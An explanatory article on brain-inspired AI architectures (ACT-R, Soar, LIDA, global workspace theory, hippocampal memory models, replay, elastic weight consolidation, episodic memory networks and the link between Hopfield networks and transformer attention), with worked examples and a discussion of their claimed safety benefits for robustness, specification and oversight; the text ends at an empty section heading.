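# Brain-inspired cognitive architectures for AI: modules, hippocampal memory, global workspaces and their expected safety benefits

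## The brain theories and the first programs built on them, 1980s and 1990s

A cognitive architecture specifies the fixed parts of a mind or an AI system (its memories, its processors and the control over them) and how information passes between those parts. A brain-inspired architecture takes this plan from neuroscience or psychology. Most of the ideas come from three features of the brain: specialised modules, which each do a particular job; the hippocampus, which stores single experiences quickly; and the global workspace, a small store whose contents reach the whole system at once. Researchers first wrote programs based on these ideas in the 1980s and 1990s, some to simulate human thinking and some to build general problem solvers. The claim that such designs would be safer than one large neural network came decades later. Its supporters expect a system of known parts to be easier to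 inspect, less likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs and easier to direct towards the intended goal.

The early programs grew out of a complaint that most psychologists studied one faculty at a time, such as vision or memory. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1990 that a theory of a single component "flirts with trouble from the start" because every bit of behaviour depends on large parts of the whole system (quoted in Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, 2004). He wanted theories of the whole mind that were precise enough to run on a computer. Two of these, ACT-R and Soar, are the oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, according to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

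### Adding 5 and 2 in ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) mainly to model human behaviour. Each of its modules processes one kind of information. One identifies objects in view, another moves the hands, another retrieves facts from memory and another tracks the current goal. Every module has at least one buffer, which holds a single item of knowledge. A central set of if-then rules responds only to the contents of the buffers, and most of the activity inside the modules never reaches it.

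The tutorial for ACT-R (2011) includes a program that adds 2 to 5 by counting upwards, as a small child might. The goal buffer holds both numbers and two empty slots, one for a running sum and one for a count. Long-term memory holds facts of the form "6 follows 5", which can enter the retrieval buffer one at a time. One rule advances the sum and another advances the count, and each fires only when the fact in the retrieval buffer matches the contents of the goal buffer. The program runs as follows, in simulated time.

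| Time | Event | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The goal "add 5 and 2" enters the goal buffer | empty | empty |
| 50 ms | The starting rule fires and requests the number after 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 ms | Memory returns "6 follows 5" | 5 | 0 |
| 150 ms | The sum rule fires and requests the number after 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 200 ms | Memory returns "1 follows 0" | 6 | 0 |
| 250 ms | The count rule fires and requests the number after 6 | 6 | 1 |
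| 300 ms | Memory returns "7 follows 6" | 6 | 1 |
| 350 ms | The sum rule fires and requests the number after 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 400 ms | Memory returns "2 follows 1" | 7 | 1 |
| 450 ms | The count rule fires and requests the number after 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 500 ms | The stopping rule fires, because the count has reached 2 | 7 | 2 |

One turn of this loop (match the buffers, choose a rule, fire it, update the buffers) is called a decision cycle. Only one rule can fire per cycle. When several match, ACT-R compares their utilities, numbers that depend on how well each rule has worked before. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes these utilities as learned priorities. Each fact in memory has a similar number, its activation, which rises with recent and frequent use and affects how quickly and reliably ACT-R retrieves it.

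The figure of 50 milliseconds per rule is a claim about people. Anderson and colleagues linked the goal and retrieval buffers to two regions of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the choice of rules to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The timing also yields predictions. In one experiment, volunteers practised two simple tasks, naming the pitch of a tone aloud and pressing a key for the position of a visual mark. The tasks took 445 and 279 milliseconds on average when done separately, and 456 and 283 when done together. An ACT-R model also showed almost no interference, because each task needs the central rules only briefly and at a different moment. This is decent evidence for the timing of the bottleneck, but it does not show that the brain contains rules like those in the table.

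### Soar, and who wrote the knowledge

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) presented their program, Soar, as an architecture for general intelligence. Soar's working memory is a network of facts about the current situation and has no size limit, whereas ACT-R has one small buffer per module. Soar chooses among operators, which are actions that can be internal (adding two numbers) or external (turning a robot).

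In a standard exercise, the program must stack three blocks from a table in a given order. Each cycle begins with new information from the senses and long-term memory entering working memory. Rules then fire in parallel. Some propose every sensible move, or operator, of which there are six at the start, while others record preferences, such as that one move is better than another or that a move is unacceptable. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to pick one operator. Further rules carry it out, any commands go to the motor system, and the cycle begins again.

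Soar registers an impasse when the preferences do not single out an operator, when no rule proposes one, or when the chosen operator has no rules for carrying it out. It then opens a substate, a subsidiary problem whose goal is to find the missing knowledge. A program might use the substate to simulate each possible move. When it reaches an answer, a mechanism called chunking can compile the conditions and the result into a new rule, or production (*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, 2026). This rule prevents an impasse the next time the same situation arises.

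Both architectures therefore learn, but Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that learning changes only the contents of their memories, not the modules or the connections between them. A person has to supply the first contents, and someone typed in every counting fact and rule behind the table above. The Soar manual also separates the architecture, which all users share, from the program that each user writes for it. Without that program, the architecture cannot solve any problem. The labour of supplying this knowledge later became a major criticism of hand-built systems.

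### Sealed modules and specialised regions

Anderson and colleagues described the information inside ACT-R's modules as largely "encapsulated", a term they took from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor listed nine marks of a mental module, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. Encapsulation is the most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). An encapsulated system uses its own inputs and stored information, and cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion persists even after a person measures the lines, because the visual system cannot use the belief that they are equal. The rest of the mind also has restricted access to a module's internal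 processing. For example, a person hears the meaning of a sentence but has no access to the steps that turned the ear's signals into words.

Fodor applied this only to input systems, meaning perception and language. He thought that reasoning and forming beliefs could not be modular, because any piece of knowledge might bear on any other (his example was that botany could in principle constrain astronomy), and how plausible a belief is depends on how it fits with everything else a person believes. A sealed system cannot make that kind of judgement. He was pessimistic about studying central thought scientifically, because researchers make progress when they can study a part in isolation and trust that it behaves much as it does in place, which only modules allow. The same reasoning bears on inspecting an AI system module by module, since the parts one would most like to check, those that plan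 and decide, are the ones Fodor thought least separable.

Later experiments have challenged the strict version, even for perception. When one flash accompanies two beeps, viewers report two flashes, and no single specialised system plausibly handles both sight and sound. Listeners who hear a cough in place of a missing sound fill the gap to suit the sentence, so they hear "*eel" as "wheel" before "is on the axle" and as "peel" before "is on the orange". Whether beliefs change vision itself is still disputed. Defenders of the strict version argue that many reported effects of belief on vision are effects on judgement or attention. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball estimated the target as farther away, but the effect vanished when the experimenters told them to report only how far away it looked.

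The weaker claim that parts of the mind have particular functions, whether or not they are sealed off from one another, has held up better. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, argued that this was the central idea of modularity and that critics had missed it. Brain imaging gives it good support. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes a 14-minute scan that can find regions in an individual that respond selectively to faces, scenes, bodies, written words, speech or other people's thoughts. The exact locations vary from person to person, so averaging over many brains can blur them. For this reason, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned people individually in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. Researchers had disagreed for a century and a half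 about whether Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, was specialised for language or served general purposes. The study found neighbouring patches of both kinds.

Brain damage also provides evidence of specialisation, since some patients lose the ability to recognise faces, see colour or perceive motion while keeping most other abilities. AI researchers use a similar method called ablation, in which they disable part of a system and record which abilities disappear. Neither method proves that a part works in isolation or does only one thing. The brain region best known for responding to faces, for example, also responds to cars and birds. AI researchers usually use "module" in the looser sense, to mean a part that does a particular job and exchanges information with other parts through a limited interface. A module is then specialised to the degree that it handles a kind of work the others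 do not.

### The global workspace

If the brain consists of specialists, something has to let them work together on problems that none of them can solve alone. The psychologist Bernard Baars offered an answer in 1988 in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. Suppose a driver is thinking about dinner when a ball rolls into the road. According to his global workspace theory, the following happens:

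1. Many specialised processors are at work at the same time, mostly without awareness. Some analyse the scene, some keep the car in lane, some call up recipes.
2. Their results compete for entry to a shared store, the workspace. The ball is sudden and urgent, and it beats dinner.
3. The store has a very limited capacity, so that while the ball occupies it most other things stay out.
4. The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the processors at once. Memory supplies the fact that children run after balls, the motor system prepares to brake, and the speech system could report what the driver saw.

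The last step explains why psychologists rely so heavily on verbal report. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) set out the theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on research into an AI language model. They point out that in humans the broadcast reaches the processors that produce speech, so the ability to report something is a good sign that it entered the workspace. They also distinguish global availability from self-monitoring. Global availability means that a selected piece of information can serve any task, as when the driver notices the ball. In self-monitoring, the system gathers information about itself, detects its own errors and tracks what it does and does not know, as when a driver notices that fatigue has slowed their reactions.

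Baars described the workspace's functions but did not specify its wiring. From 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a neuronal version. In their account, the workspace is a network of large neurons with long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex. These neurons are found throughout the cortex but are denser in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal regions. The network amplifies one representation, keeps it active and shares it.

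This version makes a prediction about timing that the psychological one did not. An image too faint for a person to notice produces a wave of activity in the visual areas that soon dies away. If the image is slightly stronger and the person sees it, activity jumps after about a quarter of a second into a strong, lasting state that spreads across the prefrontal cortex and many other areas. Dehaene and his colleagues call this jump ignition. It is all-or-none, rather than a smooth rise with the strength of the image. An image shown at the threshold of visibility produces the full response on some trials and almost none on others, with few cases in between.

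Separate evidence supports the idea of limited capacity. People counting basketball passes in a video can miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. When two tasks require a decision at the same moment, the second task can be delayed by hundreds of milliseconds. This is consistent with the ACT-R experiment, where the two tasks hardly slowed each other, because the volunteers were well practised and their decisions on the two tasks did not coincide.

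Dehaene and Naccache consider these signatures well established, but they are describing their own theory, and other researchers dispute it. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories whose experiments were agreed in advance with supporters of the workspace theory and a rival, published results that challenged both theories. The workspace theory had predicted a second ignition when an image disappears from view, and the teams mostly did not find it. They also found that the prefrontal cortex held less information about some features of the images than the theory predicted. The results did not refute the theory, but they cast more doubt on its account of the prefrontal cortex.

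Researchers also disagree about whether the theory explains experience, the felt quality of seeing red or being in pain. The steps above describe access, meaning which information a system can use for reasoning, report and control. Philosophers such as Ned Block distinguish access from experience and hold that a complete account of access could leave experience unexplained. Dehaene and Naccache in effect reject this distinction, since they hold that being conscious of something is its entry into the workspace and "nothing more, nothing less". AI design can leave the question open, because an engineer who wants modules to share information needs the mechanism of selection and broadcast either way.

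### LIDA, a workspace that runs in a loop

ACT-R and Soar have some but not all of the features of a workspace. In ACT-R, the rules compete but the items in the buffers do not, and the buffers' contents go to the central rules rather than to every module. In Soar, any rule can read working memory, but that memory has no fixed limit, so facts need not compete for a place in it.

The mathematician and computer scientist Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, built programs that followed Baars's theory more literally. In the 1990s his group worked on IDA, a program for the US Navy that exchanged e-mails with sailors near the end of a posting to negotiate their next one. LIDA, developed in the following decade, added learning and turned the theory into a general architecture.

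LIDA repeats a short, three-stage cycle several times a second. For example, when a delivery robot meets a closed door, the program first recognises objects in the incoming data and adds related memories, such as the last time this door was locked, to a model of the present situation. In the second stage, many small independent programs, which Franklin called codelets, each search that model for one kind of thing, such as an obstacle or a low battery. Codelets with related findings form coalitions, the coalitions compete, and the strongest enters the workspace. The program then broadcasts the winning coalition's contents to all the memories and processors. In the third stage, the memories store the broadcast, the procedural memory proposes actions that suit it, and a selection mechanism chooses one. The robot tries the handle, and the next cycle begins with the result.

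A decision that takes planning runs over many cycles, each with its own broadcast. The record of broadcasts briefly lists what the system was attending to at each step, which is much of the attraction for people concerned with safety. But it leaves out what the codelets that lost the competition did, as well as routine behaviour, which can run without entering the workspace. LIDA's designers also had to write the codelets and choose how to score the coalitions, so it depended on human labour, as ACT-R and Soar did.

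### Memory for events and memory for facts

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does most of the processing for perception, language and reasoning. The hippocampus is a small curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, roughly behind the ear. It exchanges signals with much of the neocortex through neighbouring regions.

Much of what neuroscientists know about how the brain divides the work of memory began with one patient. In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of both hippocampi, along with some surrounding tissue, from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Molaison kept his intelligence and most of his older memories, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He could still learn skills. Over several days he became good at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. His case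 showed that people need the hippocampus to remember new events but can learn some skills without it.

Psychologists call this memory of particular events, such as a wet afternoon in Paris, episodic memory. It includes the time, place and circumstances of each event. Semantic memory is general knowledge that is no longer tied to any one occasion, such as the fact that Paris is in France.

Today's version of Soar stores facts and experiences separately and has a third store for procedures. In an example from Laird that uses all three, a person asks the program to imagine the word "WOW", rotate it until it reads "MOM", and then say when it last saw Mom's sister. Procedural rules interpret the request and rotate the image. Semantic memory supplies the meaning of the word and the fact that a mother's sister is an aunt. Episodic memory supplies the last meeting with the aunt. ACT-R has a single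 memory for both facts and experiences, which Anderson and colleagues linked in a footnote to the temporal lobes and the hippocampus.

These programs store each episode as a record in a database, so adding one does not disturb the others. Brains and neural networks store what they learn in the strengths of shared connections, so new learning can damage old learning. The theory of complementary learning systems, published in 1995, addresses this problem.

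### How a transformer differs

The systems that now dominate AI are designed very differently. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. These language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

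The network turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and it serves as a channel that all the layers share. Within a layer, a step called attention lets one position take in information from earlier positions, in amounts that depend on how relevant that information is. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

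The model can attend only to a limited stretch of text, its context window. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Text from a conversation affects its answers only while that text remains in the window. An ordinary transformer therefore has no separate store for episodes, and its designers did not assign its parts jobs like those of ACT-R's modules. If specialised parts or a workspace exist inside one, they formed during training, and researchers have to search for them.

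### Robustness, specification and assurance

Whether brain-like parts make a system safer depends on what "safer" means. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, uses three headings from a framework that the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2018.

Robustness means behaving acceptably on unexpected inputs, including ones designed by an attacker. It also includes representing uncertainty, so that the system can tell when it can't handle an input reliably. The ACT-R adding program has counting facts only up to 10. Given 8 and 5, it would reach a running sum of 10, request the next number, get nothing back and halt. It doesn't give a wrong answer, but it has no way to recover. Soar can try to recover, because it treats missing knowledge as an impasse and starts a search for what it lacks. But an impasse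 arises only when knowledge is missing or conflicting, so a wrong rule still fires if nothing conflicts with it.

Specification means getting a system to pursue what its designers meant, even where their instructions were ambiguous or left a loophole. Designers can read explicit goals in the goal buffer, which seems to help with specification, but according to the Soar manual some goals are hard to write down explicitly. In the manual's blocks program, working memory contains no statement of the goal, and a single rule detects the finished tower and stops the run.

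Assurance, or oversight, means being able to check that a system works as intended. The old programs are impressive by this standard. A tool that comes with ACT-R pauses the program before every operation and displays the rule about to fire, the values it matched and the contents of each buffer. Nobody has anything like this for the whole computation of a large transformer. But reading the symbols alone does not explain a choice in ACT-R or Soar, because numerical activations and utilities decide which fact is retrieved and which rule wins. Laird describes a "wall" between these numbers and the symbols in working memory. The symbols also have only the meaning the programmer gave them, so Soar would run the blocks program in the same way if every block were labeled "chandelier".

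## Hippocampal memory in neural networks, 1995 to 2022

New training can erase much of what a neural network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This matters for safety as well as performance, because a system that keeps learning after testing may lose behaviour that its designers checked. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain avoids the problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus learns quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. Their theory of complementary learning systems influenced several of the memory systems that AI researchers built over the next 25 years, though fewer than the literature sometimes implies.

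### Two tasks and two weights

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a small neural network a memory test designed for people. Volunteers learn a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". They forget the first list gradually, and still recall more than half of it when their score on the second stops improving. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

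A network with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires 0 for the input (1, 0). Suppose training on A produces the weights (0.5, 0.5), which solve it. Training on B alone then reduces w₁ to 0 but doesn't change w₂, because x₂ is 0 and so w₂ has no effect on the error. The new weights (0, 0.5) solve B, but the output for A falls from 1 to 0.5.

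One pair of weights, (0, 1), solves both tasks, and the network approaches it if the trainer keeps switching between them. Correcting the error on A raises both weights equally, to (0.25, 0.75). Correcting the error on B returns w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 0.75. The next round raises w₂ to 0.875, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Mixing old and new examples this way is called interleaved learning.

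McClelland and colleagues showed the same effect in a larger network. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network had to produce the right completions ("grow", "move" and "fly"). After 500 passes through a set of facts about plants and animals, it represented oaks much like pines, and trees as closer to flowers than to any animal, although nobody had given it these groupings. The researchers then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, the network learned it more slowly and forgot almost nothing.

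Giving every item its own separate units would prevent such damage, but the overlap that causes forgetting also lets a network generalise. The only fact the network was taught about sparrows was that they are birds, yet it also gave correct answers about what sparrows have and can do, because it represented the sparrow much like the robin and the canary. With separate units, nothing it had learned about robins would have carried over to sparrows.

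The theory gives two reasons why a network that extracts general knowledge has to learn in small steps. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, so a network that fully corrected itself every time would reflect only the latest sample, whereas small corrections average over many. Second, the best change to one weight depends on the values of all the others, so large changes made together can undo each other. But an animal sometimes has to learn from a single experience. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and has to remember the place.

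### The hippocampus as a teacher

According to the theory, the neocortex represents an event such as the meeting with the lion as a pattern of activity across many neurons. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of this pattern and stores it by strengthening connections among a small number of its own neurons. It gives even similar events distinct codes, so that storing one hardly disturbs another (pattern separation). Later, part of the pattern, such as the sight of the watering hole, can reactivate the rest, including the lion (pattern completion). Connections back to the neocortex then recreate the original activity there.

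The same reactivation also occurs during rest and sleep without a cue from the surroundings, and is then called replay. Each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. Replays of one event alternate with replays of others and with new experience, so the neocortex receives interleaved training even though the events happened in sequence. McClelland and colleagues describe the hippocampus as the "teacher" of the neocortex and identify this slow transfer of memories with consolidation, which can take years in people.

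Their best evidence came from animals with damage to the hippocampus. In two experiments, rats that had the operation within a day of learning something performed at chance, while those that had it later did much better. Fading alone would have left the older memories weaker, so how or where the brain stored them must have changed in the meantime. The evidence for replay was weaker. Recordings showed that hippocampal neurons that had fired together while a rat explored did so again while it slept. They admitted that they had little direct evidence of its effect on the neocortex. By 2016 Kumaran and colleagues could cite recordings of replay at about 20 times the original speed, in step with activity in the neocortex, and experiments in which disrupting the bursts that carry replay impaired consolidation in rats.

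Experiments on rats also led to a revision of the theory. The rats spent weeks learning where in an arena to find six flavours of food. They then learned two new flavours and locations after a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena did not learn this quickly. McClelland reproduced the contrast using the network from the 1995 paper. The network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, but needed interleaved training to learn about a new bird that could only swim. Under the revised theory, the neocortex must learn slowly only when new information conflicts with what it has already learned.

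In a second revision, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus marks surprising or important events and replays them more often. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one vicious one would learn little from the exception if every experience counted equally. They note that this process could go wrong, as when one terrible event comes to dominate a person's memory in post-traumatic stress disorder. An engineer who builds a replay system must also choose which experiences to repeat.

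### Replay in an Atari player

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its network takes in recent frames and gives each possible action a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward if the player takes that action now. It learns as follows:

1. After each move, the program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a buffer of recent experience.
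2. It regularly draws a random batch of these records.
3. For each record, it compares the old Q-value with the reward that followed plus the network's best Q-value for the next situation.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

Without the buffer, a program that spent a minute in one corner of the screen would train on a minute of nearly identical frames, much as the network above trained only on penguins. Random draws from the buffer break up these runs and let the program use each experience many times.

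DQN reached or exceeded human level on many of the games, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). Kumaran and colleagues report that when the DeepMind researchers disabled replay, the program's performance dropped to at most about 30% of the level with replay. This is good evidence that replay helps a network learn a single game, but it is little evidence about forgetting between games, because the researchers trained a new network for each one. Later researchers improved the scores further by replaying the records with the largest prediction errors more often, which resembles the preference for surprising events that Kumaran and colleagues attribute to the hippocampus.

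### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay takes more storage and computation as the number of tasks grows, because the program has to store and repeat examples of each. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) drew on experiments in mice to look for a method that would not need the old examples. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the spines through which its neurons receive signals grow larger, and they stay large for months while the animal learns other things. If experimenters shrink those spines, the mouse loses the skill. The researchers concluded that the brain protects the connections that matter to an old skill by making them harder to change.

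Their algorithm, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), does the same with weights. After training on task A, it estimates how important each weight is to A. While training on task B, it minimises

loss = (loss on B) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the current value of weight i, aᵢ is its value at the end of task A, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Each weight is in effect on a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer.

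EWC uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the importance of each weight. It treats what the network learned from A as a probability distribution over weights, which then serves as the starting point for B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this distribution with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The tightness of the curve depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the error on A rises as the weights move. The full Fisher information is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, far too large to store for a big network, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

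The two-weight network illustrates a drawback of that shortcut. Let the loss be half the squared error, with both importances and λ equal to 1. After training on A the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and EWC then minimises ½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)². The first term pulls w₁ towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 0.5, so it settles at 0.25, while w₂ stays at 0.5 because no term pulls it away.

| Training | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
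|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B interleaved | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A, then B with EWC | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

EWC solves neither task here. Changing λ only moves error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 0.5. EWC fails because it discards the table entries that show w₁ can safely fall if w₂ rises by the same amount. With the full table, the penalty would be ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero for every solution of A, and training on B would reach (0, 1).

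Large networks have many more weights than a task needs, so some solution to task B is more likely to lie close to the old solution to task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, with a different shuffle for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With an equal penalty for changing any weight, it remembered the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned a long series of tasks and its errors grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found the same large reduction in forgetting, along with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

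The other test used sets of ten Atari games, which the program played in random order and returned to several times. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, giving a maximum total of 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, since the program never learned to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, though ten separate networks would have scored higher. The program also kept a replay buffer for each game, a few game-specific weights and a component that recognised which game was on, so EWC was one part of the solution and did not replace replay.

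### Memories that a network can write to

EWC protects old knowledge inside the weights, but it does not help a program act on something that has happened once. DeepMind researchers gave networks a separate store for that purpose. Alexander Pritzel and colleagues described a program with such a store, NEC, in *Neural Episodic Control* (2017). NEC also plays Atari games, and it keeps a table of past experience for every action. Each entry pairs a key, a vector that the network computes from the screen, with a value, an estimate of the reward that followed.

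To judge an action, NEC computes the key h for the present screen, finds the most similar keys in that action's table (up to 50 of them), and takes a weighted average of their values:

Q = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is a stored key, vᵢ is its value, and k measures how similar two keys are. One choice of k, given in *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018), is 1/(d² + δ), where d is the distance between the keys and δ is a small constant. If two memories are at squared distances of 1 and 4 from the current key and have values of 10 and 0, then, ignoring δ, their similarities are 1 and 0.25, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 8.

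NEC writes to the table by adding the new key and value. If the key is already there, it instead moves the stored value part of the way towards the new one, and when the table is full it overwrites the least recently used entry. A single lucky move can therefore change the program's behaviour the next time a similar screen appears, while DQN would need many small weight changes. The network that computes the keys still learns slowly, so the table and the network divide the work roughly as the hippocampus and neocortex do in the theory.

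Pritzel and colleagues compared NEC with DQN and several of its successors on 57 Atari games. NEC had the highest typical score for the first 20 million frames of play, but a version of DQN that replayed surprising experiences more often had overtaken it by 40 million. The store helped most when experience was scarce, which is also when an animal needs its hippocampus, according to the theory. The store also makes decisions easier to inspect, because a researcher can list the stored experiences behind any decision and the weight of each. But the keys are learned vectors, so the researcher cannot tell from the list why the network treated two screens as similar.

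The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), which Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2016, has a more general memory than NEC because it learns what to write and how to read it, whereas NEC follows fixed rules for both. Its memory is a grid of numbers in which each row holds one item, and a neural network called the controller operates it. To write, the controller produces a vector and spreads it over one or more rows, choosing rows that are free or whose contents resemble a key it has produced. It can first erase part of a row's contents. To read, it can compare a key with every row and average the rows, giving closer matches more weight. It can also step forwards or backwards through rows in the order in which it wrote them. These choices are all matters of degree, so the usual training method can adjust them.

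Graves and colleagues trained the DNC on randomly generated maps, then tested it on real ones, including the London Underground. The program read a list of connections and then had to follow a route or find the shortest path. At following routes, it reached an average accuracy of 98.8% on the hardest lesson after about a million training examples. The best network without an external memory reached only 37% on the easiest lesson after almost two million. Both programs could learn the general procedure in their weights, but the DNC could also store the details of a particular map in its external memory, which seems to explain the difference.

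### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The hippocampus is important for navigation as well as memory. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern. In 2020, James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and colleagues proposed that navigation and memory for events rely on the same mechanism, and built a neural network called the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) to demonstrate it.

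TEM separates the layout of an environment from the things in it. Someone who walks one step north, one east, one south and one west ends up back at the start in any city, whatever the buildings look like. Family trees have similar rules, since a mother's brother is an uncle in every family. As it moves, TEM performs these steps:

1. It updates a code for its position, g, using only the old code and the direction of the move. The network learns this rule slowly, over many environments, and it plays the part of the entorhinal cortex.
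2. It combines the position code with a code for what it observes there, x, and stores the combination at once in a fast memory, which plays the part of the hippocampus.
3. To predict what it will observe next, it works out the new position code and looks up what it has stored with that code.

The researchers trained TEM on walks through many environments that shared a layout but contained different objects. In a new environment, it could predict the correct object on returning to a place it had visited, even by a route it had never taken. A system that had memorised only which object followed which could not do this. During training, some of TEM's units developed firing patterns like those of grid cells and place cells without being programmed to. The resemblance makes TEM a plausible model of the brain, but it does not prove that the brain works in the same way, because different mechanisms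 can produce similar patterns.

Whittington and two colleagues then compared TEM with transformers in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021). In simplified form, looking up what is at position g in TEM's memory gives

Σᵢ (g · gᵢ) xᵢ

where gᵢ and xᵢ are the position code and observation from an earlier moment i, and the dot product g · gᵢ is large when the two position codes are similar. Attention in a transformer compares a query q with a key kᵢ for each earlier token and averages the corresponding values vᵢ:

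Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ) vᵢ

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and favours the highest scores. If the position codes serve as queries and keys and the observations as values, the two formulas differ only in the softmax. The researchers built a transformer this way that used each move to update its position codes, as TEM does. It learned much faster than TEM and also developed units like grid cells and place cells. But the close match depends on updating the position codes this way. An ordinary language model gets position information from word order and does not have to work out where it is from a series of movements.

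### Hopfield networks and attention

A second route from memory models to attention starts with a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns. Given an incomplete or noisy version of one, it repeatedly updates that version until it matches the stored original. Neuroscientists have often used such networks to model pattern completion in the hippocampus. The classic version can hold only a limited number of patterns before they start to interfere, and this limit is roughly proportional to the length of each pattern.

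Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues, in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), studied a modern version with the update rule

new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The vector ξ is the cue, and the columns of X are the stored patterns. The product Xᵀξ measures how well the cue matches each pattern, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. The result is a weighted average of the patterns. Suppose a network has stored (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and receives the cue (1, 0), where 0 stands for a missing number. The matches are 1 and −1. With β = 1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the new state is (0.76, −0.76). With β = 4, the first pattern gets nearly all the weight, so a single update recovers the missing number and the state is almost exactly (1, −1).

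This rule becomes attention if one multiplies the cues and the stored patterns by learned matrices to give queries and keys, sets β to 1 divided by the square root of the key length, and multiplies the result by another matrix to give values. The equivalence is exact for a single update. The paper's main theoretical result is that such a network can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with their length, and can retrieve a well-separated pattern in one update. This helps explain how a transformer can pick out one relevant token among thousands.

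Attention does not give a transformer a hippocampus. The patterns it searches last only as long as they stay in the context window, and nothing replays them to the weights, so they are never consolidated. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) still listed episodic memory among the components that large AI models lacked, although researchers had by then begun to add it to language models.

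### Which systems came from neuroscience

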